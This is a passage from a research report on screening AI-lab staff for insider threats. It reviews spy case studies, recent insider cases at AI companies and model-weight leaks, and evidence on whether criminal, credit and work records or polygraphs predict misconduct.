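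Few studies have a comparison group, and the comparisons are often poor. MITRE compared the Slammer spies with national averages. But people with clearances have already been screened, so they differ from the public in the traits that screening checks. Spies could have fewer criminal convictions than the average American and still have more than their colleagues. MITRE recognised the problem and planned to collect data on people assumed to be harmless, but still lacked funding for this when it described the project. Another team compared 30 convicted insiders with 30 founders of Fortune 500 companies, so any differences may reflect what is unusual about founders rather than how insiders differ from ordinary staff.

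Collins and Schmidt made a more useful comparison in *Personality, Integrity, and White Collar Crime* (1993). They gave questionnaires to 365 people in US federal prisons for white-collar crimes and to 344 people in positions of authority at work. The prisoners scored as less dependable and more inclined to disregard rules. However, they were not spies, and they answered after their convictions, which may have changed how they described themselves.

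Researchers could run a better study without waiting for new thefts. For each known offender, they could pick several colleagues who had the same job and access in the same year, then compare only the records that existed before anyone suspected the offender. The people coding the records should not know which ones belong to offenders. Medical researchers call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases. It would show how much more common a trait is among offenders than among harmless colleagues, but not how many offenders there are.

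### The critical-path model

Security staff often organise the warning signs using a model from Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015. In the model, risk builds through four steps, roughly in order, before a hostile act.

The first step is a personal predisposition that someone brings to the job. It may be a psychiatric condition or an addiction that affects judgement, difficulty getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, or contacts and travel that connect the person to an adversary. John Walker, for example, had burgled a petrol station as a young man, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military.

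Next comes a stressor, which can be personal, professional or financial. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian who spied for South Africa, described three years in which his mother died suddenly and his wife fell ill with cancer and died. He did most of his spying during those years. Shaw and Sellers argue that stress, which everyone experiences, is more dangerous for people who already have a predisposition.

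The third step is behaviour that others can see and that raises concern, such as security violations, unreported foreign travel or fights with colleagues. Montes, for example, reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis.

In the fourth step the organisation responds badly. Managers may ignore the behaviour, fail to investigate it properly, or make things worse by acting harshly. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked into its systems, and he said afterwards that his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. In the model, mitigating factors and successful interventions can also take a person off the path at any stage.

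Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge store of classified files in 2010, fits all four steps. She had a history of psychological difficulties, links to hackers, family upheaval and lost jobs. In the Army she posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to a counselling session about her performance. A supervisor had recommended her discharge, and the Army had ignored advice not to deploy her. After the violent episode, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

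The model describes such cases well, but little evidence shows that it predicts them. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act. They are less cautious when they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Establishing that would require looking at how many maladjusted people work for decades and harm no one.

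Some of their supporting figures would look similar for honest staff. They cite an unpublished 2010 analysis by Rhiannon Weaver in which 78 per cent of insiders had a negative experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent before they handed over protected information. These experiences included a poor performance review, a stressful environment and problems with colleagues. Most people who stay in a job long enough will have at least one of these, and the second percentage may be higher partly because more time had passed.

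The fourth step, a bad response by management, is especially hard to test because doing too little and doing too much both count. Once someone has caused harm, an investigator can nearly always find that management did one or the other. Later versions of the model also let stressors and bad responses occur at any point, which is more realistic but leaves fewer sequences that could prove it wrong.

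Shaw and Sellers suggest giving employees points for each factor and comparing the totals with those of known offenders. A high total would show that an employee resembles past offenders, but not how likely the employee is to be an offender. Hostile acts are too rare for an employer to estimate that likelihood from its own staff. According to CREST, a British centre for security research, practitioners and researchers have developed and reviewed their model over about 20 years. A lab may find it most useful as a checklist once a case is open, when managers can use it to ask what pressures the person is under and whether their own next move will make things worse.

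### Four insiders and what their employers knew

Official inquiries can show in more detail than databases what an employer knew and when. But like the databases, they leave out employees with similar personnel files who did nothing wrong.

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He betrayed more than 20 operations, and the Soviets executed several of the CIA's sources. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (1994) spent eight months on the case, building on a report by the CIA's inspector general. The committee's leaders also interviewed Ames.

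The CIA had plenty of warning signs about Ames. He had a record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his new wealth that same year, but the financial inquiry dragged on with a single investigator who also had other duties. Many at the agency believed that his wife's family in Colombia was rich. The Slammer interviewers had found that other spies also explained their money easily and were rarely challenged. They had also called the polygraph the most consistently effective security measure, but Ames passed it in 1986 and 1991.

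Aldrich Ames's drinking was a weaker clue than his paying cash for a house worth several years' salary. The CIA's inspector general found that many colleagues and supervisors had tolerated the drinking because they did not think it very unusual for officers whose careers had stalled, and they may have been right. Such a purchase was far rarer, and bank records could have confirmed or refuted his story that the money came from his wife's family.

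Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, worked with anthrax at a biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The US Justice Department concluded that he alone posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of the National Research Council later found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from.

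A panel of behavioural experts read Ivins's psychiatric records with a federal court's permission and reported in 2011 that he had been seriously disturbed before the Army hired him. It found that he had stalked women and burgled sorority houses, and that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance. He had told the Army that he was receiving treatment and had allowed it to see his records, but nobody followed this up. If the panel was right, an ordinary check would have kept him out. But the panel read the files knowing what the government believed he had done. The burglaries and stalking are much stronger grounds for exclusion than the treatment, which many harmless scientists also receive.

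Edward Snowden worked for the CIA and then as a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of documents on the NSA's surveillance programmes. A government review faulted his 2011 background reinvestigation because the investigators had not verified his account of an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend.

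It is uncertain whether a better investigation would have stopped Snowden. In a 2009 online chat that Ars Technica later published, he angrily condemned people who leaked classified information, which would have reassured an investigator who read it. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that he began downloading documents in bulk in mid-2012, about two weeks after managers reprimanded him over a workplace dispute. It described him as a disgruntled employee who had exaggerated his qualifications. Snowden says he acted because he thought the surveillance was wrong, and Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, disputed several of the committee's claims. Even in the committee's account, the warning sign was an argument with a manager. As a systems administrator, Snowden had access to far more than he needed to read, and limiting that access would have worked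 whatever his motive.

Jack Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. He posted classified material to friends on the chat platform Discord until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. Prosecutors said that his school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate overheard him talking about guns and petrol bombs, and that local police had then refused him a firearms permit. He still received a Top Secret clearance in 2021.

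His colleagues had more specific evidence. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that members of the unit knew of up to four suspicious incidents. In September 2022 someone saw him writing notes on classified intelligence. The next month supervisors told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job, and in January 2023 a colleague caught him doing it again. He kept his access throughout. A few people knew most of the story but withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if any one of them had reported everything, the leak would probably have ended months earlier.

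## Insider cases at AI companies

The known insider cases at AI companies are a criminal conviction, a pending prosecution, a civil suit and two leaks of model weights that began with people the lab had given a copy. A much larger number of applicants have used false identities to get technical jobs in many industries. There are too few cases at AI companies to tally them as researchers did with spies, but several are documented in enough detail to consider which screening practice could have caught the insider sooner.

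### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data-centre systems that train and run its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. According to *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), the files ran to more than 2,000 pages and included designs for the sixth generation of Google's own AI chip. They described the systems that run models and did not include a model's weights.

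Prosecutors said Ding avoided Google's controls by pasting text into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. While still employed by Google, he spent about five months in China helping the start-up raise money and then founded his own company.

Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after noticing that he had uploaded more files from China. He told the investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. Its staff searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Camera footage showed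 that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while he was abroad. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies to counter economic espionage, complains that an employer can't find out whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Ding's outside work was easier to discover, because he advertised the stolen designs to investors as his company's advantage. A rule that staff declare outside work, combined with occasional searches of public business records, might have exposed him months earlier.

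The December interview was Google's easiest opportunity to investigate further. Google had correctly flagged the suspect but apparently accepted his explanation. Searching a year of one employee's logs takes little effort and does almost no harm to an innocent person, so it would have been worth doing even if Google thought he was probably telling the truth.

### xAI and a departing engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its Grok models and resigned in late July to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had sold about $7 million of company shares, copied confidential files to a personal system three days before resigning, and renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. It said that its staff discovered the copying in a review of security logs about two weeks after he left, and that he admitted taking files when they confronted him. A judge temporarily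 barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while the case proceeded, but the order did not decide whether xAI's allegations were true.

If xAI's account is right, the timing fits CERT's finding that most thieves of intellectual property act within about a month of leaving. Many employers watch staff more closely once they give notice, but by then Li would already have had the files. When someone resigns, a lab therefore has to review their past logs before their last day. The share sale would have been a poor warning sign, because engineers at fast-growing companies sell shares for many reasons.

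Lyons counts three cases of theft for China from Apple's self-driving car programme. In each, prosecutors charged the individuals but not the companies that he says commissioned the thefts.

### Weights that leaked from outside the lab

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta has never publicly named the person responsible. It had already given the weights to so many people that screening them all for trustworthiness would have been impractical. Meta released the next version openly a few months later.

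The leak of a model from Mistral, a French AI company, is closer to a theft of unreleased weights. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" online, and users soon noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and shared with a few customers to start working with them quickly. The leaked copy was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a copy's source.

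Mistral could not have run a background check on the person who leaked its model, because that person worked for another company. A lab that gives its weights to a partner depends on the partner's hiring and supervision as well as its own. The lab can require screening in the contract, but it would usually do better to keep the weights itself and let the partner use the model through an interface. The watermark could not prevent the leak, though watermarks may deter people who know about them.

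### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In the most recent case, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of trying to record executives. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at the company since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

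The evidence that Alfozan planted the device is mostly circumstantial but fairly detailed. The charge is based on an FBI agent's affidavit, which Gioino (2026) describes in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. The agent wrote that about six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, to design an audio recorder with an encrypted memory card. Cameras recorded him near the room on ten days that month, although only executives and their assistants could book it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a similar recording board in a bag with his wallet and ID.

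It is unknown what the device captured, if anything. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files from it. The company and the Justice Department have described the contents as encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been". OpenAI also said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

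Prosecutors have not charged the former OpenAI engineer with espionage or theft, and his purpose is the most disputed part of the case. They say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI start-up, and that he searched OpenAI's internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, AsiaOne reported. They also say he held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* adds their allegation that a Saudi military official bought the tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the engineer's bail, whatever the amount.

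But on 24 November the magistrate judge who had first kept Alfozan in jail allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The judge said the government had "no spy story" at that point, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December.

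Nobody has reported anything in Alfozan's past that a background check should have found. He had been a legal resident of the United States since 2020. A clearance investigator would have asked about his contacts with foreign officials. Failing to declare one would have been serious, but a contact he declared might have meant little, because a Saudi engineer at OpenAI would be an obvious person for a new Saudi AI company to approach.

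Behavioural monitoring had the best chance of catching the engineer, but his behaviour stands out mainly in hindsight. Questions about meeting rooms are routine, and plenty of staff walk past an executive suite on ten days in a month. His questions about who would attend meetings with Saudi ministers were odder for an engineer with no part in those meetings. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had received an alert about the engineer's questions before the discovery and got no reply by publication. Ordinary physical security would have helped whatever the engineer's motives. The room had no camera when he allegedly planted the recorder, and a routine sweep for devices doesn't depend on deciding which employee looks suspicious.

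The case has also drawn attention to how much OpenAI staff could read. According to AsiaOne, former employees said that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one doesn't contain the model weights.

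### Applicants under false identities

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities, chiefly to earn money for the state. Christina Chapman of Arizona admitted running a laptop farm at her home that helped these workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies and earn about $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but the FBI has warned that some copied their employers' code and demanded a ransom for it. In a case the Justice Department announced in June 2025, one of these workers had accessed export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

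KnowBe4, a security training company, described in 2024 how it hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The company held four video interviews, compared the applicant's face with the photograph on the application, and ran a background check. The applicant passed the check because the identity belonged to a real American. The photograph was a stock picture that the applicant had altered with AI. KnowBe4 sent out a laptop, and security software detected an attempt to load malware on the evening it was first used. Staff isolated the machine within about half an hour, and the company said it had lost no data.

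A background check searches the records under a name, but it may not establish that the name belongs to the applicant. Searching more databases does not help if the stolen identity has a good history. Meeting the applicant, inspecting the original documents and handing over the laptop in person would defeat most stolen-identity schemes. Staff who work with weights usually come to an office, so the larger gap is probably among remote contractors and suppliers' employees.

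AI has made the fraud easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the job, although some of them seemed unable to program or write professional English without it. A technical interview by video is therefore weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. In its 2026 securities filing, Anthropic also warned investors about applicants with false identities. Such filings list possible risks, so the warning is not evidence that an impostor has worked there.

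### Which practices could have caught them

The table compares the cases with the four screening practices. Its entries are judgements made in hindsight, and those for Li and Alfozan assume for the sake of argument that the allegations are true.

| Case | Background check | Clearance adjudication | Continuous vetting | Behavioural monitoring | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | No: thefts began three years after hiring | Possibly, through questions about outside work | Possibly, through business records | Yes: uploads, travel and badge use | An upload, then his investor pitch |
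| Li, xAI (alleged) | No known sign | No known sign | Unlikely | Yes: copying before he resigned | A review of logs after he left |
| LLaMA, Meta | Impractical for so many recipients | Impractical | Impractical | No, once the files had left Meta | The leaker published the files |
| Mistral | Only by the customer | Only by the customer | Only by the customer | Only by the customer | The leaker published the files |
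| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | No known sign | Possibly, through questions about foreign contacts | Unlikely | Possibly: internal searches and visits to the room | Staff found the device |
| North Korean workers | Only if it ties the person to the identity | Probably, through interviews in person | Unlikely | Often: malware or remote control of a laptop | Varies; malware at KnowBe4 |

Behavioural monitoring performs best in the table, partly because the relevant log entry is easy to find once the culprit is known. The number of false alarms is unknown, because nobody has published how many innocent engineers at Google uploaded a file from abroad in the same month, or how many at OpenAI asked about meeting rooms.

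### What so few cases can show

None of these cases establishes that an employee stole a frontier lab's unreleased weights. The Mistral case comes closest, but the person worked for a customer and the model was already old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, and OpenAI's statements about Alfozan give no reason to revise that.

The absence of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose, using invented staff numbers, that five labs each gave 300 people access to weights for three years, or 4,500 person-years in total. If each person had a chance r of stealing the weights in any year, the probability of no thefts would be (1 − r) to the power of 4,500, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 in 1,500. A clean record would therefore be compatible, at the usual statistical standard, with any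 rate up to that level, or about one theft per lab every five years. If only a fifth of thefts became public, it would be compatible with up to about one theft per lab every year. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't establish that from the public record.

Both leaks of weights are public because the leakers wanted to share the files, and Ding's case came to light after he promoted his company on a stage. Someone who copied weights for an intelligence service and stayed in the job would do neither, so cases of that kind are probably missing from the public record.

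A company that did discover such a person might say nothing. Lyons says it might fear retaliation by China as well as the usual bad publicity. He also points to a US accounting rule under which companies must disclose a loss only if it is probable and they can estimate it, which they rarely can when the loss depends on what a rival will do with stolen technology. He contrasts the ten to twenty economic espionage cases that the Justice Department brings each year with "thousands of incidents", but offers no source for the larger figure.

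## Studies of whether criminal, credit and work records predict misconduct

Case files of spies have no comparison group, but researchers can get one by following everyone an employer hires and comparing the later conduct of people with and without a given record. They have done this for soldiers, call-centre staff, financial advisers and police officers. None of these studies covers AI researchers or measures espionage.

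### Criminal records

The US military normally bars people convicted of felonies (serious crimes) but grants some waivers. In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (2018), Lundquist, Pager and Strader used personnel files to follow 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. About 5,000 of them had felony records, according to The Society Pages (2016). The military discharged 6.6 per cent of these recruits for a legal offence, against 5 per cent of recruits without felony records, according to Lundquist's university, UMass Amherst (2018). Recruits with felony records were no more likely to leave because of poor performance, and they were 32 per cent more likely to reach the rank of sergeant than similar recruits without them.

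The main weakness is that the results cover only former offenders who had passed a demanding review. Before granting a waiver, recruiters considered the seriousness of the offence, the applicant's age at the time, references and an interview, and a felony waiver needed approval from the top of the recruiting command. Military life may also affect the figures, since supervised recruits have fewer chances to offend but are more likely to be caught. Earlier military research had mixed results. Lundquist and colleagues cite a government audit that found no difference in early departures, and a thesis on the Marines in which recruits with felony waivers were 17 per cent more likely to leave as unsuitable.

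Minor, Persico and Weiss, in *Criminal background and job performance* (2018), studied 10,699 civilians whom US employers hired between 2008 and 2014 for sales or customer service jobs, mostly in call centres. Employers dismissed 5.9 per cent of the sales staff for misconduct, and sales staff with a criminal record were about 34 per cent more likely than the others to be dismissed for it. The link was weaker in customer service and could have been due to chance. The study used the broad definition of misconduct from unemployment insurance, which can include swearing or frequent absence.

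This study also covers only people who got the job. Employers hired about 20 per cent of applicants, and a criminal record lowered an applicant's chance of being hired by about 4 percentage points, so those hired despite a record were probably better than the typical applicant with one. Minor and colleagues point to a similar effect in the military data, where recruits with lesser offences did worse than those with felonies, perhaps because the military had examined them less closely.

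In the call-centre data, employers who collected criminal records had no less misconduct than those who did not. This is only a rough test of whether checking records helps an employer. Employers who check may be those with more to lose, and the comparison is based almost entirely on customer service staff, because nearly all the sales staff worked for employers who checked.

### How quickly a conviction loses its value

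An old conviction predicts new offending much less strongly than a recent one. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used the records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in New York State in 1980. For each later year, they estimated the chance of a new arrest among people who had not been arrested again until then, and compared it with the arrest rate for all New Yorkers of the same age. The two rates met after 3.8 years for people first arrested for burglary at 18, and after 7.7 years for those first arrested for robbery at that age.

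That comparison is lenient, because the general public includes people with recent arrests. The public's rate was also based on the number of arrests, so someone arrested three times in a year counted three times. Compared with people who had never been arrested, those with an old arrest still had a slightly higher risk after 20 years. An employer willing to accept a yearly risk up to 5 percentage points above that of people never arrested would have to wait about five years after a property offence at age 18, and about eight after a violent one.

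Blumstein and Nakamura (2012), in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, repeated the work with later years and with data from Florida and Illinois, because New York in 1980 could have been unusual. Among people first arrested at 19 or 20, the yearly risk of another arrest fell below 10 per cent after about three to six years. It took about 9 to 14 years to fall below 3 per cent, which is close to the risk for someone never arrested. The main limitation for an employer is that the study measured arrests, most of which had nothing to do with work.

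RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) ranks time since the last conviction as the most reliable predictor of reoffending, and also lists age and number of convictions. It reports that about 75 per cent of people with a first conviction don't get a second within ten years, and that the type of crime is not a reliable predictor. Blumstein and Nakamura did find that people tended to repeat the same type of crime, especially violence, but the tendency faded with time. For a job that involves valuable files, a fraud conviction from last year may therefore deserve more attention than a recent assault, but after ten years the distinction matters little.

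Employers often require applicants to have stayed out of trouble for a fixed number of years. *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (2017) found that such rules can set the acceptable risk so low that many employees with no record would exceed it.

### Credit records

Employers check credit reports on the theory that people in debt are careless or tempted to steal. Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer found in 2012 that employees' credit histories were unrelated to their performance ratings or to citations for misconduct, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*. Demos' *Discrediting Workers* describes an earlier report by the same researchers, which covered 178 people in finance and debt-collection jobs, 70 of whom had since left. A large employer commissioned and paid for that research.

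A sample of that size can easily miss a real effect. If a third of the staff had overdue debts, the rates of overdue debt among those who left and those who stayed would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (Bernerth and colleagues, 2012) compared employees' actual credit scores with their supervisors' ratings of them. The sample was about 200 people, according to *The Perils of Employment Credit Checks* (Gelbach, 2015). Supervisors rated people with better scores as better at their jobs and more helpful to colleagues, but the scores did not predict stealing, cheating or other misconduct. Supervisors can report only the misconduct they notice, so an employee who stole without being caught would have been rated as honest.

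*No Credit Where Credit Reports Are Due*, in strategy+business, describes a longer survey, which found that workers with worse credit did not have slower wage growth than others. Wages are a reasonable measure of productivity but a poor measure of honesty.

These results give an employer no good reason to reject an applicant over debt, though they do not prove that debt is harmless. A credit report lists borrowing, so it would also not have shown Ames's cash purchase of a house.

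### Earlier misconduct at work

US financial advisers have public disciplinary records, which allow a much larger comparison. Between 2005 and 2015, 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many found work at other firms. Part of the fivefold difference may come from the job, since an adviser who sells risky products to inexperienced clients will attract complaints year after year. At some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent of advisers had a record, so the employer probably matters as well as the person.

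*The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) used 30 years of data on 98,000 full-time Florida police officers to study those who found a new police job after being fired. At any time, about 3 per cent of working officers had previously been fired by another agency (Good Authority, *What happens when a police officer gets fired?*, 2020). Grunwald told the *Washington Post* that such officers were fired "about twice as often as others" (Linderman, 2020). They were also more likely to receive complaints about their moral character. The researchers could not determine why agencies had fired them, so some dismissals may have been for poor work or a quarrel with a chief. Agencies that hire fired officers may also be worse run than others, which could lead to more misconduct regardless of whom they hire.

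An unstable work history is a weaker predictor of misconduct. In the call-centre study, applicants who had held one full-time job for less than six months in the past five years were about 18 per cent more likely to be dismissed for misconduct than those with no such job. The applicants reported their own job histories, and some presumably left out their shortest jobs.

### Conduct in private life

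Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) examined whether dishonesty at home predicts dishonesty at work. They matched customer data that hackers had stolen from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, to police officers, financial advisers, executives and people accused of white-collar crimes. Paying users were more likely to have engaged in professional misconduct. The data cover only people who used one website and whose names the researchers could match, and the study compares groups without showing that an affair came before the misconduct.

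Kennedy (2014) also found that people who misbehaved off duty were much more likely to misbehave at work. If the same people reported both kinds of conduct, part of the link could come from some of them being more candid than others. The link was weaker among people who thought their employer's policies were fair, so a lab could work on the fairness of its policies without asking about employees' private lives.

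Even if private dishonesty predicts misconduct, a lab has no acceptable way to collect information about it. If staff expected the lab to search for affairs, those having one would also have a new reason to hide it, and someone trying to recruit an insider could threaten to reveal it.

### Relative and absolute risk

In the military study, 6.6 per cent of recruits with felony records were discharged for a legal offence, compared with 5 per cent of other recruits. The difference looks large in relative terms, at 32 per cent, but small in absolute terms, at 1.6 percentage points. If the military had replaced 1,000 recruits with felony records with people without them, it would have avoided about 16 such discharges. It would also have rejected 934 people who were never discharged for a legal offence.

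A relative risk also doesn't show what share of offenders have such a record. At the rates above, the 5,000 recruits with felony records would account for about 330 of roughly 65,000 discharges for legal offences, or one in 200. The table estimates this share for other groups. The estimate for sales staff assumes that they were as likely to have a criminal record as the whole call-centre sample. For advisers with a record, whose risk was five times the average, the table converts that figure into a comparison with advisers who had clean records.

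| Record | Share of staff who have it | Risk compared with other staff | Share of new offenders who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony, US military | 0.4% | 1.3 times | 0.5% |
| Any criminal record, call-centre sales | 11.5% | 1.3 times | About 15% |
| Dismissal by another agency, Florida police | 3% | About 2 times | About 6% |
| Earlier misconduct, financial advisers | 7% | About 7 times | About 35% |

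Earlier misconduct in the same occupation is by far the most informative record in the table. But about 65 per cent of advisers who go on to offend have clean records, so an employer who refused every adviser with a record would still hire most future offenders.

### How far this applies to AI researchers and to espionage

A criminal record check will find very little at a frontier lab. Americans with a misdemeanour conviction earned an average of $26,900 in 2017, according to Prison Legal News, and few people who go on to research jobs at leading labs have a serious conviction. If four of a lab's 400 people with access had a criminal record, and a record raised the risk of being harmful by a third from 1 in 200, each of the four would have about a 1 in 150 chance. Many of their convictions would also be old, and an arrest at 19 has probably lost most of its predictive value once a researcher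 has finished a doctorate and worked for several years.

Other findings may not apply to AI researchers and engineers, who have better job options than the workers studied. For example, call-centre staff with a criminal record stayed about 19 days longer than their colleagues and were less likely to quit, possibly because few other employers would hire them.

Espionage differs even more from the misconduct in these studies. Swearing at customers or getting arrested in a bar fight may reflect poor self-control, while spying may require years of patience. Employers also notice absence and swearing more readily than careful theft. Finally, a foreign intelligence service may pick engineers for their clean records, which doesn't happen with call-centre workers.

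The finding that people repeat the same kind of misconduct in the same kind of job is the most likely to apply to staff with access to model weights. An engineer who took code from one employer has shown that they are willing and able to do it again. This extrapolates from studies of financial advisers and police officers, and screening for past theft would miss anyone who has never stolen before.

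### Which records are worth checking

Labs should verify identity, degrees and past employment for everyone who will have access to weights. These checks don't depend on a statistical link between a record and later harm. If a university has no record of a doctorate that an applicant claims, the lab has found either a mistake or a lie, and can ask the applicant about it. The lab should contact universities and former employers using contact details it finds itself, because an impostor can supply a fake referee. It should also check identity documents in person, to catch impostors like the one KnowBe4 hired. A wrong date on a CV is usually an honest error, so the lab should let the applicant explain it.

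The next most useful thing to check is conduct in earlier technical jobs, particularly whether the applicant took files or evaded access controls. AI researchers have no public disciplinary register like the one for financial advisers, and many former employers will confirm only job titles and dates. Court records can reveal lawsuits over trade secrets, but a lawsuit presents only one side's allegations, and companies sometimes sue to discourage staff from joining a rival. A lab should find out how the case ended before drawing conclusions.

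A criminal check is cheap and may occasionally find a recent conviction for fraud, theft or hacking that is directly relevant to the job. The evidence supports considering such convictions individually, within the limits of employment law, and ignoring old or minor ones. A blanket ban on applicants with criminal records would exclude many harmless people but few of those a lab should worry about. In the United States, it would also disproportionately exclude Black and Hispanic applicants.

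There is too little evidence that credit scores predict misconduct to justify using them in hiring. A string of short jobs is also weak evidence in a field where companies constantly recruit each other's staff, although it is easy to ask why someone left each job.

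## Experiments and validity studies of polygraphs, integrity tests and personality tests

Some employers test people with a polygraph or a questionnaire about honesty or personality. Researchers have run hundreds of studies of these tests, but nearly all concern mock crimes, petty theft or bad behaviour at work.

### How polygraph screening differs from a criminal investigation

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. Most of the research concerns the comparison question technique, which mixes specific questions about the matter under investigation with general questions about past misconduct. In theory, liars react more strongly to the specific questions, and honest people react more strongly to the general ones. But no bodily response is unique to lying, and an honest person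 who fears being disbelieved may react as a liar would.

Police questioning a suspect about a known event can ask something precise, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" An examiner screening staff has no known event to ask about and must use broad questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone without authorisation. An engineer who once talked too freely about a project over dinner may not know whether the honest answer is yes. Broad questions also resemble the comparison questions, which probably makes the difference between reactions to the two smaller and harder to interpret. Screening applicants adds another difficulty, because the examiner must predict future spying from something like past drug use.

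### The 2003 review of polygraph research

The National Research Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, mainly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median accuracy of these studies was 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seven field studies, which used the files of police forces and polygraph examiners, had a median of 0.89. Among studies in which the test wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of honest people, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

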